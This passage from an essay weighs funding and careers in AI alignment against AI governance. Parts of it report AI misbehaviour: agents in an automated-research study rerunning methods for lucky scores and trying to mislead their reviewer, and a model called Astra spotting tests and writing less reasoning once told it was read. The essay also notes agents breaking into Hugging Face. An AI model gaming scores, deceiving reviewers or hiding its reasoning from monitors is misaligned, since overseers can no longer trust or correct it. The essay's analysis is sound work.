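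Smaller funders report similar trouble. FAR.AI, a research group that also passes on a $12 million grant to other researchers, says on its *Grantmaking* page that it considers only people nominated by established experts, because it can't evaluate more. By contrast, Britain's AI Security Institute has supported 60 projects in the first round of its Alignment Project, which has now raised £27 million. That is encouraging, though the sum is small compared with the billions people expect.

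The shortage of mentors also makes it harder to hire grantmakers. Coefficient says it can take on only so many early-career people before it needs more experienced managers. Its technical team looks for people who could succeed as researchers, so a new grantmaker may be someone who would otherwise have mentored three newcomers. Hiring that person makes sense if fundable projects are held up by a lack of grantmakers to review them, but not if they are held up by a lack of mentors.

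Prizes could distribute money with less of this labour. The $10 million Ansari X Prize for private spaceflight attracted 26 teams, who together spent more than $100 million. But its judges could easily tell whether a craft had reached space. A prize for aligning a system smarter than humans would need a test that nobody has devised and people to judge the entries.

### What happened when American research budgets grew

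The best-known test of rapid growth in research funding comes from medicine. The US Congress doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, from about $13.6 billion in 1998 to about $27 billion in 2003, an increase of about 15% a year. Applications grew along with the budget, and their success rate stayed at around 30%. Then budget growth slowed, and by 2006 the success rate had fallen to about 20%.

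Part of the reason is that a grant commits money for several years. Suppose every grant lasts four years with equal annual payments, and the budget has been growing by 15% a year for long enough that new grants grow at the same rate. If new grants then cost *N* a year, the agency's budget is

*N* × (1 + 1/1.15 + 1/1.15² + 1/1.15³) = 3.28*N*

If the budget stays at 3.28*N* the next year, 2.63*N* of it is already committed to grants from the past three years, which leaves 0.66*N* for new grants, a fall of 34%. Universities had also hired scientists and built laboratories during the doubling, so more people were competing for those new grants.

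The NIH's experience therefore shows that growth creates commitments and expectations, and that ending it can hurt people who relied on it. It doesn't show that the field was unable to absorb the money as it arrived. An end to growth is a bigger worry in AI safety, because Coefficient's commitments there are on course to grow about sixfold in two years and much of the new wealth depends on the share prices of AI companies. The field already lost one funder suddenly in 2022, when the FTX Future Fund collapsed with the cryptocurrency exchange that financed it. Some groups had made plans around grants the fund had promised.

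This doesn't necessarily mean funders should wait. Coefficient argues that organisations need time to hire and plan, so money today is worth more to them than the same amount in two years. The mentor example supports this for money that trains mentors, but not for money that arrives after the places are full. To avoid the NIH's problem, a funder could keep enough money in reserve to finish the grants she has started and continue the best ones, though this would leave less for new projects now.

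New money can also go to higher salaries rather than more research. Most research spending pays for staff, and training more scientists takes years. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998), the economist Austan Goolsbee found that extra US federal spending on research raised scientists' wages significantly, especially in fields close to defence such as physics and aeronautical engineering. He concluded that the usual estimates of how much research the spending produces could be 30 to 50% too high. The higher wages also made research more expensive for companies that received no federal money.

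In the mentor example, donors who spent $72 million when there were places for 300 researchers might just raise each salary from $200,000 to $240,000. The field would appear to have absorbed 20% more money, but it would do no more work. This is a reason to distrust spending figures, including the rapid rise in AI safety grants, as a measure of capacity.

Goolsbee's result probably overstates the problem for junior alignment staff. He studied a whole country's scientists, whose numbers rise slowly, while alignment is a small field that can recruit from a much larger pool of machine learning researchers. Higher salaries could attract people who now work on making models more capable, and some donors would count drawing them away from that work as a benefit in itself. Experienced alignment mentors are much scarcer, so raising their pay might mostly move them between safety groups. The same goes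 for the few policy experts who understand AI and have worked in government.

### Whether automated researchers change the limit

If AI systems can do alignment research, a technical group may need fewer people and more computers. Anthropic published evidence for this in August 2026. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models. These included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong) and giving harmful help when a user disguises the request.

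For each behaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, wrote it up and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program then scored the result on three to five public tests. The agents could see one another's scores and build on the best methods. They weren't allowed to train on test questions or copy behaviour from a stronger model, and the researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

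The score was the share of the gap that a method closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect result. It was a geometric mean across the tests, so a method that did not improve the result on one of the tests scored zero overall. The agents improved the scores for all ten behaviours. Their leading methods also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

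For comparison, 28 people with experience in alignment research had up to eight hours each to design a method. They produced 30 ideas covering seven of the ten behaviours, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, while each person received $150 an hour. At those prices, five agents running for 48 hours each cost $960, less than the $1,200 for one person's full eight hours. The $960 doesn't include the cost of the chips that trained the models.

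Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* says that agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and humans closed 20%, but the comparison favored the agents. Their result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, while the people submitted one idea each time and couldn't improve it after seeing a score. The human figure is also an average over six people, and the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is indirect and that researchers at leading companies might have had stronger ideas.

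In 30 runs where the agents started from a human idea, they did about as well as in 30 where they chose their own direction. This result is more telling about how many new people the field can use, because for this kind of task the field may not need more people to suggest ideas. But the agents relied heavily on ideas that people had already published. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods were versions of one known technique. When the researchers removed the initial survey of past work, the sycophancy score fell from about 29% to 21%, though they tried this only once.

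Anthropic also tested whether an agent could help align a stronger model than itself. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours preparing training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. It made more than 50 attempts, and the best closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. The agent was optimising for the same automated audit that produced the final score, so the score may overstate how well it did. Nobody checked whether the gains would survive further training on other tasks.

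A monitoring system caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Mostly they re-ran an unchanged method in the hope of getting a better score by luck, but in eight cases they tried to mislead the system that reviewed their proposals. The monitor checked the agents' written reasoning, where these plans usually appeared, so it might miss an agent that hid its intentions better.

These results suggest that computing power can replace some research staff when people already know what the failure is and how to measure it. In an earlier study of automated researchers, Anthropic said that the main constraint was shifting from proposing and carrying out ideas to designing evaluations. People still have to do much of this design work. A test that measures the wrong thing will lead the agents to solve the wrong problem, and for a new or rare failure there may be no test.

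People also have to read the results. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three cases at the research group Arcadia Impact. It found that a single run produces a couple of hundred batches of code and dense, jargon-filled text, and that researchers who looked through them often formed mistaken impressions.

The difficulty is greater for work with no clear score, such as deciding whether an argument for a system's safety is sound. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) warns that agents under pressure to satisfy reviewers will tend to make the mistakes reviewers are least likely to notice. Agents built from the same model may also make the same mistakes, so agreement between them is weak evidence that they are right. Irving, whose new organisation received Coefficient's $160 million, co-wrote the paper.

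In the mentor example, suppose agents could do the work of all 300 junior researchers at almost no cost. If each mentor still had to check every project as carefully as before, she could still oversee only three. The field would do the same amount of research for far less than $60 million, so it could use less money than before. If automated tests did two-thirds of the checking, she could oversee nine. The increase in research therefore depends on how much of the checking the field can safely automate.

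Spending on computing could still rise a lot. Chen and colleagues expect some of the harder failures to appear only after an agent has worked for days. Testing 150 methods for 30 minutes each takes 75 hours of computing, but testing each for two days takes 7,200. Donors could pay for the extra computing, although AI companies may fund much of it anyway for commercial reasons. Companies are less likely to fund research on failures that customers haven't met and benchmarks don't measure, and donors still need to find experienced people to do that work.

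## Which people should work on which problem

The three-factor formula compares one more unit of effort in alignment with one more in the rest of governance, as if the same newcomer could supply either equally well. But someone who can debug a training run may be very bad at persuading a senator's staff.

Take two invented people, Ana and Ben, who could each spend the next year on either kind of work.

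| | Alignment units a year | Governance units a year | Governance given up per alignment unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 8 | 0.8 |
| Ben | 3 | 6 | 2 |

Ana is better than Ben at both governance and alignment. In a year, she can produce either 8 units of governance work or 10 of alignment work, so she gives up 0.8 units of governance for each unit of alignment. Ben gives up 2. Because Ana gives up less, she has a comparative advantage in alignment, and Ben has one in governance even though he is worse at it than Ana.

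Ana and Ben's best choices also depend on the relative value of the two kinds of work. Let a unit of governance be worth *v* units of alignment. Ana's year is worth 10 in alignment and 8*v* in governance, so she should choose governance only if *v* is above 1.25. Ben's year is worth 3 in alignment and 6*v* in governance, so he should choose governance if *v* is above 0.5. Between 0.5 and 1.25, Ana should do alignment and Ben should do governance. Below 0.5 they should both do alignment, and above 1.25 they should both do governance.

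A ranking of the fields shows only whether *v* is above or below 1. If *v* is 1.1, the next unit of governance is worth more than the next unit of alignment, but Ana does more good in alignment (10 against 8.8). If *v* is 0.6, alignment ranks higher, but Ben does more good in governance (3.6 against 3).

In the earlier worked example, alignment had 300 units of effort, the rest of governance had 1,200, and *v* was 0.375. Ana and Ben should therefore both join alignment. As others join, the next unit of alignment loses value and *v* rises. It reaches 0.5 when alignment has 400 units, after which people like Ben should choose governance. People like Ana should keep joining alignment until it has at least 1,000 units. When everyone was interchangeable, the switch to governance came at 800.

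Ana's switching point is 2.5 times Ben's. The break-even ratios from the headcounts ran from 0.8 to 3, so a skill difference this large can matter as much as the dispute over how many people each field has. The skill difference would matter very little if the next unit of effort did a hundred times as much good in one field as in the other.

### When the choice depends on other people

Ana could make that choice without knowing anything about Ben. 80,000 Hours' *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?* makes the same point with a similar pair of people. If the value of each person's work doesn't depend on what others do, everyone should take the job in which they would do the most good. Comparisons with other people start to matter when there are few posts to fill, or when one role is useless without another.

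Suppose *v* is 1.5 and each field can pay for one new person. A year of Ana's work is worth 12 in governance and 10 in alignment, while a year of Ben's is worth 9 in governance and 3 in alignment. Both would do the most good in governance. If Ana takes the governance post and Ben the alignment post, they produce 12 + 3 = 15. If they swap, they produce 10 + 9 = 19. Ana should therefore take the alignment post, even though she would do less good there, because that leaves the governance post for Ben. If Ben will only work on alignment, she should take the governance post.

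80,000 Hours faced a case like this in its early days. Benjamin Todd and his colleague Matt were each deciding whether to run the organisation or take a well-paid job and fund it. They judged that Todd would be the better chief executive and Matt could earn more, so Todd ran it, although earning might have been his better option if Matt's abilities were ignored. This comparison is easy for two people who know each other but much harder for several hundred strangers. 80,000 Hours suggests starting from the job in which you would do the most good on your own, then adjusting if you learn something about the others.

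People who disagree about *v* can also gain by cooperating. Suppose Ana thinks a governance unit is worth 2 alignment units and Ben thinks it is worth 0.4. If each follows their own values, Ana produces 8 governance units and Ben produces 3 alignment units. If they swap, Ana produces 10 alignment units and Ben produces 6 governance units. The total value rises from 19 to 22 by Ana's values and from 6.2 to 12.4 by Ben's. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Comparative advantage* calls this kind of exchange moral trade.

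*Comparative advantage in the talent market* urges effective altruists to put personal fit first, even if that means working in a cause they don't consider a top priority. The swap shows that this is good advice only if somebody in the other cause does the same. If Ben moves to governance and Ana stays there, he loses 0.6 units a year by his own values.

### Retraining, rivals and not knowing your own fit

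Switching fields takes time, which the example of Ana and Ben has so far ignored. Suppose a unit is worth the same in either field, Ana already works in governance, and retraining for alignment would take two years in which she produced nothing. She would lose 16 units during retraining and then produce 2 more a year than she would have in governance, so she would need eight years of alignment work to break even. If Ben worked in alignment and spent two years retraining for governance, he would lose 6 units, then gain 3 a year, and break even after two years of governance work. If Ana expects the important decisions about AI to come within five years, she should stay in governance.

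Ana may also have competitors for the job. If she would produce 10 units in an alignment post and the runner-up would have produced 9, hiring her adds 1 unit, plus whatever the runner-up produces elsewhere. Her contribution is therefore 6 units if the runner-up produces 5 in governance, but only 1 if the runner-up goes to work for a bank. 80,000 Hours recommends asking hiring managers how good the other candidates are and what they would do if turned down. It also suggests asking how large a yearly donation the organisation would accept in place of the applicant.

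Sometimes no runner-up is good enough. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of writing on hiring in the field, reports that many training fellowships take fewer people than they have room for. It also cites anecdotes of generalist openings that drew hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom met the employer's expectations. If the employer would rather leave the post empty than hire the runner-up, Ana adds all 10 units.

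People also don't know in advance how productive they would be in each field. Consider a graduate who is sure she would produce 5 units a year in governance. In alignment, she has a one-in-four chance of producing 12 units a year and would otherwise produce 2, for an average of 4.5. Going by the averages, she should choose governance and produce 50 units in ten years. But if a year is long enough to find out how productive she is in alignment, she should try it first and switch to governance if she produces only 2. That gives her about 65 units on average (ignoring retraining), because she spends the other nine years in alignment only if she is more productive there.

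A year may not be long enough to judge how well someone suits the work. When MATS interviewed employers in late 2025, some said that a three-month fellowship often fails to distinguish researchers who can work independently from those who do well only under close supervision. Effective Altruism Concepts warns that thinking about comparative advantage can focus people on their current skills and discourage them from learning new ones.

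### What employers lack

The MATS interviews are among the best recent evidence on which skills are scarce. John Teichman spoke to 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, most of them from technical AI safety and fewer from governance. He calls the result a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. Besides more mentors, technical employers wanted "research taste", the ability to pick promising questions and drop bad ones without being told. Governance employers wanted people who know policy and have worked in government. Many of their technically strong candidates didn't know which agencies exist, how Congress differs from the executive branch, or how policy is made.

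Employers also expected to need fewer juniors for technical work within two to five years, as AI takes over more of it. Junior engineers often accept badly designed AI code that experienced engineers would notice. Somebody who starts retraining now for a junior engineering role could therefore qualify just as those jobs become scarcer. Teichman hasn't formally checked the predictions in the previous MATS report, from 2024, though he thinks they were right in direction.

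Many more newcomers are training in research than in governance. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026, and gives a rough guess in the mid-hundreds for the number who finish governance fellowships each year. If the research fellows are mostly technical, McAleese's headcounts imply three or four new fellows for every existing technical worker, against roughly one for every governance worker. These numbers are rough, but someone about equally good at both will probably face more competition to enter technical work.

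Governance doesn't seem to be short of applicants. GovAI, a research organisation that trains people for careers in AI policy, received 18,000 applications in 2025 and hosted 81 seasonal fellows, or more than 200 applications for each place, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). MATS had about 2,200 applicants and made 120 offers in its summer 2026 round, or about 18 applicants for each offer, according to an analysis of its selection process (MATS, 2026). Application counts depend on how easy the form is and how widely people share it, so they can't show that GovAI's fellows are better. But they do suggest that governance lacks particular experience rather than people who want to do the work.

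Some people can't get the jobs in which they have an advantage. A job in the US government may require citizenship, a security clearance or a law degree, and a lot of American policy work has to be done in Washington. If an Indian engineer would be excellent at a job that requires US citizenship, that job still counts for zero when she compares governance with alignment research, which she could do in London.

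### Where trainees end up

MATS reports that about 80% of its alumni now work in AI safety or security, but such a figure depends on who answers. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) reported that 78% of respondents were working on alignment or on controlling AI systems, but only 72 people, or 46% of those surveyed, had replied. The true share could have been anywhere from 36%, if none of the others did such work, to 90%, if all of them did. MATS warns that successful alumni were more likely to respond to its 2025 survey, which 123 alumni answered.

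That newer survey also asked alumni how the programme had helped them. They mentioned better skills 32 times, a stronger résumé 30 times, professional connections 24 times and a mentor's reference 21 times. So part of what MATS does is certify people who were already capable. This is useful to employers, but a high placement rate therefore doesn't show how many extra researchers the programme has created.

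GovAI says that about 60% of its alumni have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after their fellowship, but gives no sample size. This figure can't be compared directly with MATS's 80%, because MATS counts any work on AI safety or security. GovAI leaves out temporary jobs and graduate study, and counts alumni who move to other AI safety work as having left for another field.

The Horizon Institute for Public Service has placed more than 80 technical experts as fellows in the US government and think tanks since 2022, mainly in AI and biotechnology policy, according to its *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)*. Its *2026 Horizon Fellowship* lists the Senate Commerce Committee and an office of the Department of Energy among the places where they have worked. This record is some evidence that technical experts can move into policy. But Horizon picked people who looked likely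 to succeed, and the number of placements doesn't show how many stayed in policy afterwards.

### Governance jobs for technical people

Ana's 8 units of governance might be her output in a job writing memos about legislation. If she has the skills for alignment research, some other governance jobs may suit her better. Suppose she could produce 12 units a year by designing tests that a regulator uses to decide whether a model is safe to release. She should then choose governance whenever *v* is above 0.83, instead of only when it is above 1.25.

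Some jobs combine technical and governance work, and more programmes now train people for them. MATS has tracks in technical governance and computing infrastructure. ERA's *Our Winter 2026 Fellows* lists a separate technical governance group, including one fellow who is building a way to identify AI agents for private governance schemes in Singapore. Former participants in GovAI's programmes founded Trajectory Labs, which builds safety evaluations for AI companies. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites unpublished data indicating that governance employers badly need people with both technical and policy knowledge, and points to skills in evaluation, security, hardware and writing technical standards.

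Evaluation for governance, unlike evaluation for research, has to tell officials how much a model's capability, such as explaining how to make a pathogen, raises the chance of an attack. In 2025, Luca Righetti at GovAI estimated that if AI enabled 10 percentage points more science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack, the yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1%. That would mean about 12,000 extra expected deaths a year. Six subject experts and five skilled forecasters reviewed his analysis and gave similar central estimates, all very uncertain. This kind of evaluation requires knowledge of biology and statistics, and some idea of what a regulator can do with the results.

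Monitoring computing power also needs engineers. A law might apply to any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. If a company trains a model for 60 days on 5,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, the total at full speed would be 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data. The law applies if the chips averaged 40% of full speed (1.04 × 10²⁵ operations) but not if they averaged 35% (0.91 × 10²⁵). A lawyer can't determine the average speed from the statute, so someone has to examine the logs and judge whether they are genuine.

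Engineering skills are also useful for treaties. Two countries that agree to limit training runs need a way to verify each other's compliance without handing over their models, and Dafoe's essay for the Future of Humanity Institute mentions verification as an area where technical advances could help states coordinate. So an engineer who becomes convinced that governance matters more could work on verification rather than become a lobbyist, which might waste her training.

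### Whether appeals to advantage preserve an accident

Casper gives a reason to distrust all of this. He wrote in 2025 that the AI safety community's focus on technical alignment "can be explained, in part, by its cultural makeup". Technical people founded and filled the community, and they like well-posed technical problems. If that's right, telling members to follow their advantage will send most of them into alignment, and they will then attract more people like themselves. The same advice would have sent most members into governance if the founders had been lawyers.

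Byrnes doubted that the community still looks like this. He pointed to MIRI's move into policy and guessed that 80,000 Hours steers about as many people towards governance and outreach as towards alignment, though he said he didn't know the ratio. McAleese's nearly equal headcounts support Byrnes, but the fellowship numbers support Casper, since research programmes turn out several times as many people as governance programmes.

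Even if Casper is right about the history, it doesn't change what Ana can do this year. She gives up 0.8 units of governance work for each unit of alignment work, whether she learned to program because of a wise plan or because her brother had a computer. The history does matter when deciding whom to recruit next. Suppose *v* is 1.1 and everyone in the field is like Ana. None of them should switch, since each does 10 units of good in alignment and would do 8.8 in governance. But suppose a recruiter could bring in Maya, a former legislative aide who would produce 14 units of governance work a year, worth 15.4. The recruiter should choose her over another person like Ana if they cost the same to find and train. If Maya cost twice as much, the recruiter should keep looking for people like Ana.

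A recruiter also has to allow for her own effect on *v*. With logarithmic returns and 500 people in governance, one newcomer lowers the value of the next by 0.2%, which she can ignore, but a programme that adds 250 people lowers it by a third. Advice that is right at first may therefore become wrong as more people follow it.

Comparative advantage can even counteract the accident Casper describes. 80,000 Hours imagines a community that needs half its members in research and half in operations, but in which 70% are best suited to research. Research gets too many people if everyone follows personal fit, but not if members compare themselves with one another and those who lose least by switching move to operations. Similarly, a good programmer who writes clearly and doesn't mind meetings may belong in governance if there are hundreds of better programmers, even if programming is her strongest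 skill. 80,000 Hours thinks people often call themselves analytical because they compare themselves with the general public, when they should compare themselves with their colleagues.

Hiring practices make it harder to correct the imbalance. Teichman found that employers put most trust in having worked with a candidate or in a strong recommendation from someone they know. That is sensible when a bad hire would do serious damage, but it favours people who already know AI safety researchers, which legislative aides usually don't. To reach such people directly, GovAI planned an autumn 2026 round of its part-time policy course for staff in Congress and the executive branch, who already know how government works and need to learn about AI.

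The difference between assigning people and recruiting them also affects how to read calls for more governance work. In *Safety-concerned EAs should prioritize AI governance over alignment*, a 2024 forum post, the user sammyboiz sets aside the fact that effective altruists tend to be "more tech-savvy" and have their advantage in technical work. That is reasonable in an argument about whom the community should recruit, but a reader deciding on her own career has to count that advantage. If sammyboiz persuaded Ana that governance was 10% more valuable per unit, she should still do alignment, and she should switch only if the difference were more than 25%. She could also do some of what the post suggests, such as writing letters and putting up posters, in the evenings.

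## When progress in one field depends on the other

The calculations so far add the value of alignment work to the value of other governance work, which is valid only if progress in one field doesn't change the value of progress in the other. Dafoe points out in an essay for the Future of Humanity Institute that it can. Work on competition between AI developers and work on safety are sometimes substitutes, because less intense competition can reduce the burden on safety research, and better safety research can make competition less dangerous. They are sometimes complements, because understanding the risks of a race could help safety researchers choose what to study, and better technical methods for verifying what a developer is doing could help countries cooperate.

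### If both must succeed, or either is enough

Let *a* be the chance that alignment succeeds and *g* the chance that the rest of governance does, and assume that neither chance affects the other. If a good outcome requires both, its probability is

*a* × *g*

If either is enough, the outcome is bad only when both fail, so the probability of a good outcome is

1 − (1 − *a*) × (1 − *g*)

Take *a* = 0.6 and *g* = 0.2, and add one percentage point to one of them.

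| | Chance of a good outcome | Gain from one more point on *a* | Gain from one more point on *g* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both needed | 12% | 0.2 points | 0.6 points |
| Either is enough | 68% | 0.8 points | 0.4 points |

When both are needed, an extra point on one field helps only if the other succeeds. Alignment succeeds 60% of the time and governance 20%, so an extra point on governance has the larger gain. When either is enough, an extra point on one field helps only if the other fails. Governance fails more often, so alignment now has the larger gain. The priority reverses even though alignment is part of AI governance in the broad sense in both models.

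The fields are complements in the first model. If *g* rises from 0.2 to 0.4, the gain from a point on alignment doubles to 0.4. In the second model they are substitutes, and the same rise in *g* cuts that gain from 0.8 to 0.6.

However, a percentage point may cost a funder much more in one field than in the other. If a point on alignment costs $10 million, governance is the better buy when a point there costs less than $30 million in the first model, or less than $5 million in the second. The right choice depends on which model is true only if a point on governance costs between $5 million and $30 million.

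Under the first model, the field with the lower chance of success should get the money if raising either chance by one percentage point costs the same. But a field's chance may be low because progress there is expensive. If another $10 million would raise either chance by a twentieth of its present level, it could take *a* from 0.6 to 0.63 or *g* from 0.2 to 0.21. Either change would raise the chance of a good outcome from 12% to 12.6%, so the money would do equal good in either field.

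### Safety methods that companies can ignore

The case for putting governance first is strongest when both fields are needed, because AI developers may not use what alignment researchers find. *Safety-concerned EAs should prioritize AI governance over alignment* argues that a company might ignore an outside researcher's safeguard because adopting it would take time and effort, and attributes this to a "race to the bottom". A 2026 post from the blog The Counterfactual goes further, claiming that technical alignment matters only if the law requires leading companies to apply it, and that without legislation every technical advance in safety is "effectively optional".

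People inside the companies describe the same pressure. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter in which they wrote that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone (reprinted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*). In *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026), Luisa Rodriguez, a podcast host at 80,000 Hours, explains that each week a company holds back, its rivals can release a better model and win over its customers, investors and researchers. She notes that in 2025 OpenAI changed its safety framework so that it could relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections.

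Suppose researchers have a 30% chance of finding a method that works, and companies have a 50% chance of adopting it voluntarily and a 90% chance if a law requires it. The chance that researchers find a method and companies adopt it is 15% without the law and 27% with it. The law also makes the research more valuable, because raising the chance of finding a method by one percentage point raises the combined chance by 0.9 points instead of 0.5. The research still has value without the law, unless companies would never adopt the method voluntarily.

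Companies do adopt some methods for their own reasons. Training on people's judgements spread because it made chatbots more useful. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes another way practices spread in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few recruits do this, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice, and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Amodei is defending his own company's strategy, and he doesn't say how many practices have spread this way. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz calls the dynamic "cool", but worries that candidates may name a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would give other companies a false idea of how much it matters.

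OpenAI's behaviour supports both sides. Rodriguez reports that after OpenAI found its model Astra was extremely good at hacking, it paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and run more tests. The pause was expensive, and no law required it. But she says that outside testers later told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, and that the company released the model anyway.

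Research can also make a law less necessary by making a safeguard cheaper. A safeguard might cost a company $100 million in delays and lost customers, save it $60 million in lawsuits and repairs, and spare everyone else $500 million of harm. The company wouldn't adopt it, though the world would be $460 million better off if it did. A law could require the safeguard, or researchers could cut its cost to $50 million so that the company would profit from adopting it. Either would be enough, so the law and this kind of research are substitutes. Only outside pressure will get a company to adopt a safeguard that will always cost the company more than it saves.

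When a method and a law are both necessary, work on the slower one should start first, whichever field it belongs to. If dangerous systems are eight years away, and the method takes seven years to develop and the law three years to pass, researchers who wait for the law will have only five years to do seven years' work.

### Rules that need methods

Governance also depends on technical work, because a regulator can't require a test that nobody knows how to build. Mowshowitz supports Amodei's proposal for compulsory risk reports, but doesn't know how a law could specify a report that would be hard for a company such as xAI or Meta to game. He adds that the major companies already test their models before release, so a law that only required testing might change little.

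According to Rodriguez, Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, so its good behaviour in a test didn't prove that it would behave well elsewhere. Companies also read a model's written reasoning to find out what it is doing, but when testers told Astra that someone was reading its reasoning, it wrote down much less. Until researchers improve these tests, a law that requires companies to pass them could give false reassurance.

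Suppose a law bars companies from releasing any model that fails a safety test, and the test catches 30% of dangerous models. The law would stop 30% of them if companies always obeyed it, and 15% if they obeyed it half the time. A test that caught 60% would double both figures. Better enforcement and a better test are complements here, and the case for spending on either depends on what each improvement costs.

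The open letter's signatories asked the US government to support work on both "technical and governance tools" for slowing AI development, because neither exists yet. Some of those technical tools, such as ways to verify how a company uses its chips, are outside alignment. A funder could therefore accept that governance needs technical work and still fund verification instead of alignment research.

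### Which governance work fits which forecast

A comment thread under the 2024 post shows why governance shouldn't count as one activity. One commenter argued that alignment had turned out much easier than people expected in 2015, since chatbots followed instructions and didn't resist being shut down. Another pointed out that this still supported the post's conclusion, because governance was the better use of effort if alignment was nearly hopeless, and alignment needed less help if it was easy.

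The first commenter replied that the two cases call for different governance work. If alignment is very hard, people should build ways to delay AI until someone can be reasonably confident that it is aligned. If alignment is easy, it is more important to stop rogue actors from misusing AI and to keep AI from making a catastrophic war more likely. (The commenter's evidence was from 2024, and OpenAI's agents have since broken into Hugging Face.)

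Byrnes's two routes to survival, a halt or safe practices that people actually follow, help to make this precise. Let *h* be the chance of a lasting halt, *a* the chance that researchers work out safe practices, and *d* the chance that people follow them. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is then

*h* + (1 − *h*) × *a* × *d*

A halt is a substitute for alignment, because it works even if alignment fails. Getting people to follow safe practices is a complement, because it achieves nothing if there are no such practices. With *h* = 0.1 and *d* = 0.5, the results for hard and easy alignment are:

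| | Alignment is hard (*a* = 0.3) | Alignment is easy (*a* = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of avoiding catastrophe | 23.5% | 46% |
| Gain from one more point on a halt | 0.85 points | 0.60 points |
| Gain from one more point on adoption | 0.27 points | 0.72 points |

If equal effort produces equal progress in every kind of work, someone who thinks alignment is hard should campaign for a halt to AI development, while someone who thinks it is easy should work on getting alignment techniques adopted. A donor who gives to "governance" without knowing which kind of work it funds may be supporting the one that her own forecast implies is less useful.

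One kind of governance work can even damage another. Mowshowitz's *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* describes a dispute about campaigns that urge companies to stop building superintelligence whatever their rivals do, and urge their employees to quit. Alexander supports a global pause but thinks it probably won't happen. He argues that survival would then depend on companies that take alignment seriously, and that these campaigns make that fallback less likely to work.

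Suppose such a campaign raises the chance of a halt from 10% to 15%, but lowers the chance that companies follow safe practices from 50% to 40%, because the employees who cared most have left. If alignment is hard, the chance of avoiding catastrophe rises from 23.5% to 25.2%. If alignment is easy, it falls from 46% to 42.2%. This fits Alexander's view, as Mowshowitz summarises it, that the strategy makes sense only to someone who thinks alignment is close to hopeless or makes similar assumptions. Mowshowitz disagrees and thinks resigning and raising the alarm obviously works. The attention that followed Coxon's resignation from Anthropic is some evidence that resigning can move public opinion, though nobody knows how much it changed the chance of a halt.

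### Buying time for alignment research

Governance can also help alignment by giving researchers more time to work. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses "pacing the frontier" to mean moderating when AI systems above some capability level are developed in a country or worldwide. The basic reason for doing this, according to *on restraining ai development for the sake of safety*, a personal essay by an Anthropic employee, is that developers need enough time at each stage to make sure the systems they build next won't destroy humanity, and research takes time even when AI helps with it.

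In September, Amodei (2026) argued for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He thinks AI has advanced much faster since the summer because AI systems increasingly help build their successors. The attack on Hugging Face also alarmed him, and he worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the whole internet. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside every leading company, that companies in democracies agree on limits, and that democratic governments then seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

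In 2023, Amodei thought a pause made little sense because researchers would have had little to do with the time. He compares studying the alignment of that year's models to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can learn much more from them. He believes "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists four uses he has in mind for that time: running the companies' operations more carefully, improving alignment, understanding what happens inside models, and testing them for longer.

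Cotton-Barratt's model of a problem of unknown difficulty gives a rough estimate of the value of an extra year. Suppose 600 researchers have three years to solve a problem that could take anywhere from 10 to 100,000 researcher-years. Their 1,800 researcher-years give them a 56% chance of solving it. A fourth year brings the total to 2,400 and raises the chance by about 3 points. Hiring 200 more people for the original three years would have the same effect.

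With 6,000 researchers, the extra year would still add about 3 points, because it would still increase total effort by a third. So under logarithmic returns, a delay doesn't become more valuable as the alignment field grows, at least within the range of plausible difficulties. A delay would become more valuable with a larger field if returns diminished more slowly.

Three points is not a great reduction in risk, so Amodei's claim requires the extra year to be unusually productive. It might be, because researchers would then have the strongest models to study and AI agents to help them. If these advantages made the extra year ten times as productive as each of the first three, it would add about 16 points. A delay in 2023 would have come too early for researchers to have them. The same reasoning suggests slowing down as late as is safe, though nobody knows exactly when that is.

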